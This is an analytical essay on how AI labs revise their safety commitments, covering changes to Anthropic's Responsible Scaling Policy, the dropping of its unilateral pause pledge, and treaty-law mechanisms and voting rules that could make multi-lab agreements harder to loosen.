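Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original policy, published in September 2023, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. The 2023 announcement, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit*, called the commitments a "current best guess". Anthropic's board could change them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

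Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of eight revisions. The last column classifies them by the kinds in the first table.

| Version | Main change | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Full assessments after six months of improvements to a model, not three; more general testing rules | Number and duty |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New weapons threshold; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Number and duty |
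| 2.2, May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Duty |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Duties to delay depend on rivals | Duty |
| 3.1, April 2026 | States that Anthropic may consider pausing in other cases too | Clarification |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Duty |
| 3.3, May 2026 | New definition of the threshold for novel weapons | Number |
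| 3.4, July 2026 | New definition of the automated research threshold; fewer staff have to receive full risk reports | Number and duty |

Some of these changes corrected mistakes. Anthropic found that assessing models every three months made its teams run frequent tests when they should have been improving the tests. The teams would have had to keep doing this if nobody could revise the policy.

Version 2.2 is harder to judge. Anthropic argued that the dangers its security standard addressed did not depend much on the few employees able to steal a model. That may be right, but the change took effect eight days before Anthropic first applied the standard, to Claude Opus 4. Developers invite suspicion when they relax a requirement just before they have to meet it, even when their reasons are good.

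Version 3.0 dropped the unilateral pledge. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this had not yet happened. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. According to Firstpost, the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

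In place of the pledge, the policy has an appendix on competitors. It requires Anthropic to delay in two situations.

| Anthropic's position | Rivals' safeguards | Must Anthropic delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Clear lead | Any | Yes, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| No clear lead | Strong at every relevant rival | Yes, until its own safeguards are as good |
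| No clear lead | Weak at one or more | No, though it may choose to |

These duties start only with a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or that doubles the pace of AI progress. They also require clear or strong evidence about Anthropic's rivals, which Anthropic judges itself. Anthropic has no duty to delay in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which is probably the most dangerous of the three situations. The company could argue that a pause would achieve the least there.

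The policy adds some protection in that situation. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risk its rivals already create, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. The company must also say publicly when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

### What the critics objected to

The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was binding itself "to the mast".

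A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that if the policy was conditional, it could have said so directly, and that Anthropic employees had not described it that way. The distinction matters for drafting because a conditional promise specifies in advance the event that ends it, so rivals and the public can check whether that event has happened. An author who can amend a promise at will can decide afterwards what ends it. The warning in the earlier versions put Anthropic's policy somewhere between these two kinds of promise.

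GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the research institute's initial reaction was "rather negative", but notes that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguard. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no lab's safety promises were worth anything. A commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long Term Benefit* had already argued that the policy never strictly required a pause and that Anthropic was unlikely to make one.

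Later in the year Anthropic did delay a model, though it had not pledged to. Thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reads the company's October share prospectus as treating pacing as something the whole industry must do. In November the company announced the delay in pretraining and a 14-day waiting period, which Amodei hopes "to formalize over time". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone decides when the delay ends. A rival deciding whether to hold back could not have relied on this delay, any more than on Anthropic's earlier promise to pause, which it had withdrawn.

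### Terms that their author can unfix

Anthropic uses one procedure for every change to the policy. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose the change, the board approves it after consulting the Trust, and the company publishes the new text by the day it takes effect. Anthropic followed these steps both to adopt a new definition of a threshold and to end the pause pledge, and neither change required advance notice.

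Giving the Trust a veto would help, though perhaps less than it appears. thezvi reports that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The board could also amend the rule that gives the Trust its veto over risk reports, and would only have to consult the Trust first. A term is fixed only if someone outside the company, such as a legislature or the other parties to a contract, can refuse to change it.

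A company acting alone can still make a promise harder to abandon by requiring a delay before any loosening takes effect. If Anthropic's policy had required twelve months' notice of such changes, the old pledge would have covered every model it trained in 2026. The notice rule would also have to apply to its own repeal, or the board could repeal it and then drop the pledge without notice.

### How treaties divide the work

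Governments have faced the same problem with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they can speed up or slow down the phase-out of a listed chemical through an "adjustment". The parties receive the proposal at least six months before they vote. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. Six months after formal notification, the adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it, without ratification.

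Adding a new chemical takes a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The parties added hydrofluorocarbons this way in 2016. A majority can therefore change how fast every country must cut the chemicals the protocol already covers, but it cannot force a country that objects to control a new one.

AI labs could copy the division, but the effects of a change may be harder to predict. Phasing out a known chemical by a set date has fairly predictable costs, whereas a small change in a capability threshold could stop a lab's main project. This is another reason to limit how far a majority can move the threshold.

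Under Article 19 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can exclude or modify a clause's effect on itself by making a reservation, but only when it joins the treaty. It can't do so if the treaty forbids the reservation, if the treaty permits only other reservations, or if the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. Under a similar rule, a lab joining a containment agreement could decline to help pay for joint testing if the text allowed that, but it could not opt out of containment. It also could not opt out of a clause after joining because the clause had become inconvenient.

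Article 41 covers side agreements between some of the parties. If the treaty doesn't mention such agreements, two states can change its terms between themselves only if the change leaves the other parties' rights and obligations intact and does not undermine a term essential to the treaty's purpose. They must also tell the other parties about the change.

Suppose two of five labs agree to shorten their waiting period from 60 days to 30. The other three must still wait 60 days while competing with faster rivals, which speeds up the race that the clause was meant to slow. That deal should fail the test in Article 41, but a deal between the same two labs to share more test results than the text requires should pass. Article 41 comes close to putting the distinction between fixed and tradable terms into law, but it applies only to states, so labs would have to write its test into their own agreement.

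### Paying to escape

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled trade agreements between governments that don't know what political pressure they will face later. They found that an escape clause makes agreements easier to reach and longer lasting, provided that using it carries a penalty. A government under exceptional pressure accepts the penalty, breaks the rule for a while and returns to compliance, whereas without the clause it might leave for good.

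Suppose a waiting period costs a lab $50 million in nine years out of ten and $400 million in the tenth, and the agreement lets the lab pay a fee to skip it. If the fee is $20 million, the lab will pay it every year. If the fee is $500 million, the lab will never pay it and may break the agreement in the tenth year. If the fee is $200 million, the lab will comply in nine years and pay in the tenth. The fee should also reflect the harm to everyone else, so paid exemptions suit waiting periods and reporting deadlines but not containment, where nobody could pay for the damage.

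Another form of flexibility is the limited term, which Barbara Koremenos studied in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). Parties that can't predict how an agreement will divide its benefits may sign for a fixed period, learn how it works and then renegotiate. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ran for 25 years before its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Frontier labs are similarly uncertain about who will lead in two years, but they would need a much shorter first term.

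### Leaving, and who is released

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys nine treaties on weapons and the environment. None of them specifies what finding would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and so end it for all parties. Their exit terms mostly cover states that want to leave early.

Several arms treaties let a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, reversed it before the notice ran out, and announced it again in 2003. Many states still do not accept that withdrawal as valid. Requiring a state to give reasons therefore helps others judge its exit but may not prevent it.

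Treaties also differ in whether they still bind the remaining parties after one leaves. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from one country ended the treaty for every party two years later, and Japan gave that notice in 1934. When the United States left the Paris climate agreement, the other members remained bound.

If one of five labs leaves a containment agreement, the parties could keep containment in force and suspend the departing lab's benefits while they renegotiate the tradable terms, as they could after a breach. If the exit instead released the other four labs from all their obligations, a single departure could remove all the protection. If it released them from none, they would bear burdens that a competitor did not.

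### Two proposals for ending limits on AI

Finke mainly discusses when governments should relax a limit on the computing power used to train AI. His proposal is for states and assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed. He compares possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria, in order of importance: whether they track the real danger, preserve national sovereignty, can be verified, and have worked before.

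Every way of deciding when the limits should end has a weakness. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it tracks the danger poorly, and developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI incidents would be weak evidence that more powerful models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident on purpose. Progress in safety research tracks the danger best, but experts don't agree on how much progress is enough.

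Finke recommends limits that last five years while a new organisation drafts the conditions for relaxing them. The conditions must cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society, and the parties must approve them. If the parties can't agree, they may extend the limits by two years or end them. Finke does not say what happens if they can't agree on that either. The limits would presumably lapse, since they are due to end after five years, which gives an advantage to any government that wants them gone. Keeping the limits in force during a deadlock would remove that advantage but make governments more reluctant to sign.

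A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose that figure because the fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. A longer notice might let a country outside the agreement catch up before a member could respond, but the members that stay also need time to react. If they need six weeks to react and an outsider needs four months to catch up, any notice period in between protects everyone, but if the outsider needs only a month, no period does.

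The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also binds states, but its halt could last for decades. Finke quotes three of its conditions for lifting the restrictions: an "established consensus" that methods for aligning superintelligence work, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a globally monitored project that develops AI "with due caution". The consensus would be the hardest to establish, because the phrase does not specify whose agreement counts or how much dissent is allowed.

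The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would let the parties change the computing thresholds after it takes effect. The thresholds may have to fall over time as training methods become more efficient. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first, because fewer decision-makers can respond faster.

Some of these features could carry over to an agreement among companies.

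| Feature | Could companies use it? |
|---|---|
| A fixed term followed by a review | Yes, with a term of months or a year or two |
| A separate body that drafts the conditions for relaxing limits | Yes, if the companies can't replace it when they dislike its draft |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Yes, if an outsider confirms the event |
| Changes decided by the two leading parties | Hardly, since two market leaders would be setting limits for their competitors |
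| Sanctions and chip controls against outsiders | No, these need governments |

Companies buy one another, which states seldom do, so a lab could escape a pause by selling its model and research team to a firm that never signed. The agreement should bind whoever acquires them.

Finke also suggests that companies turn their existing conditions for releasing a model into sufficient conditions for relaxing an international limit. This would make company policies useful to treaty drafters, but companies that want the limit lifted have a reason to make the conditions easy to meet.

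### Making it easier to tighten than to loosen

Making a rule easier to change helps labs correct mistakes, but it can also let them gradually weaken the rule. We can compare these risks under different voting rules. Suppose five labs vote independently on proposals to loosen a threshold. Each lab has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a justified proposal and, because looser rules save it money, a 60 per cent chance of supporting an unjustified one.

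| Votes needed to loosen | Justified proposals that pass | Unjustified proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 99% | 68% |
| Four of five | 92% | 34% |
| All five | 59% | 8% |
| Three of five, plus an outside assessor | 89% | 14% |

The last row assumes that the assessor approves 90 per cent of justified proposals and 20 per cent of unjustified ones. Requiring a fourth vote halves the number of unjustified proposals that pass and blocks few additional justified ones, but requiring unanimity blocks two in five justified proposals. The assessor stops more unjustified proposals than the fourth vote does and lets through nearly as many justified ones. The assessor's advantage is probably larger in practice, because labs facing the same commercial pressure will tend to vote together.

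Tightening an obligation can require fewer votes than loosening it, such as three, because a mistaken tightening usually wastes time or money and the parties can reverse it. A delay in responding to a dangerous model may do much more harm. Some existing texts already favor tightening. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes Amodei's proposal for a legal waiting period that an agency could lengthen, with no matching power to shorten it. Anthropic's policy also discourages the company from making its safety goals less ambitious just because it can't meet them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the old versions of completed or substantially changed goals, so outsiders can check what changed, though the goals are not binding. OpenAI's "evolving limits" need a similar rule against loosening them for convenience.

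If commitments are easy to tighten, three labs that already meet a costly standard could impose it on the other two to hurt them. A double majority like the Montreal Protocol's could protect against this by requiring support from both the leading labs and those behind them. With only five labs, however, these groups would be very small, so one lab might gain a veto. Competition law is another reason for caution about tightening, because an agreement to delay products further is riskier than an agreement to release them sooner.

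If tightening a limit takes three votes but loosening it takes four votes and an assessor's approval, a lab may oppose even a sensible precaution for fear that it could never be removed. The parties could let an emergency tightening take effect at once and expire after six months unless four labs or the assessor confirms it. The original limit would not expire, so a deadlock would return them to the old level of protection.
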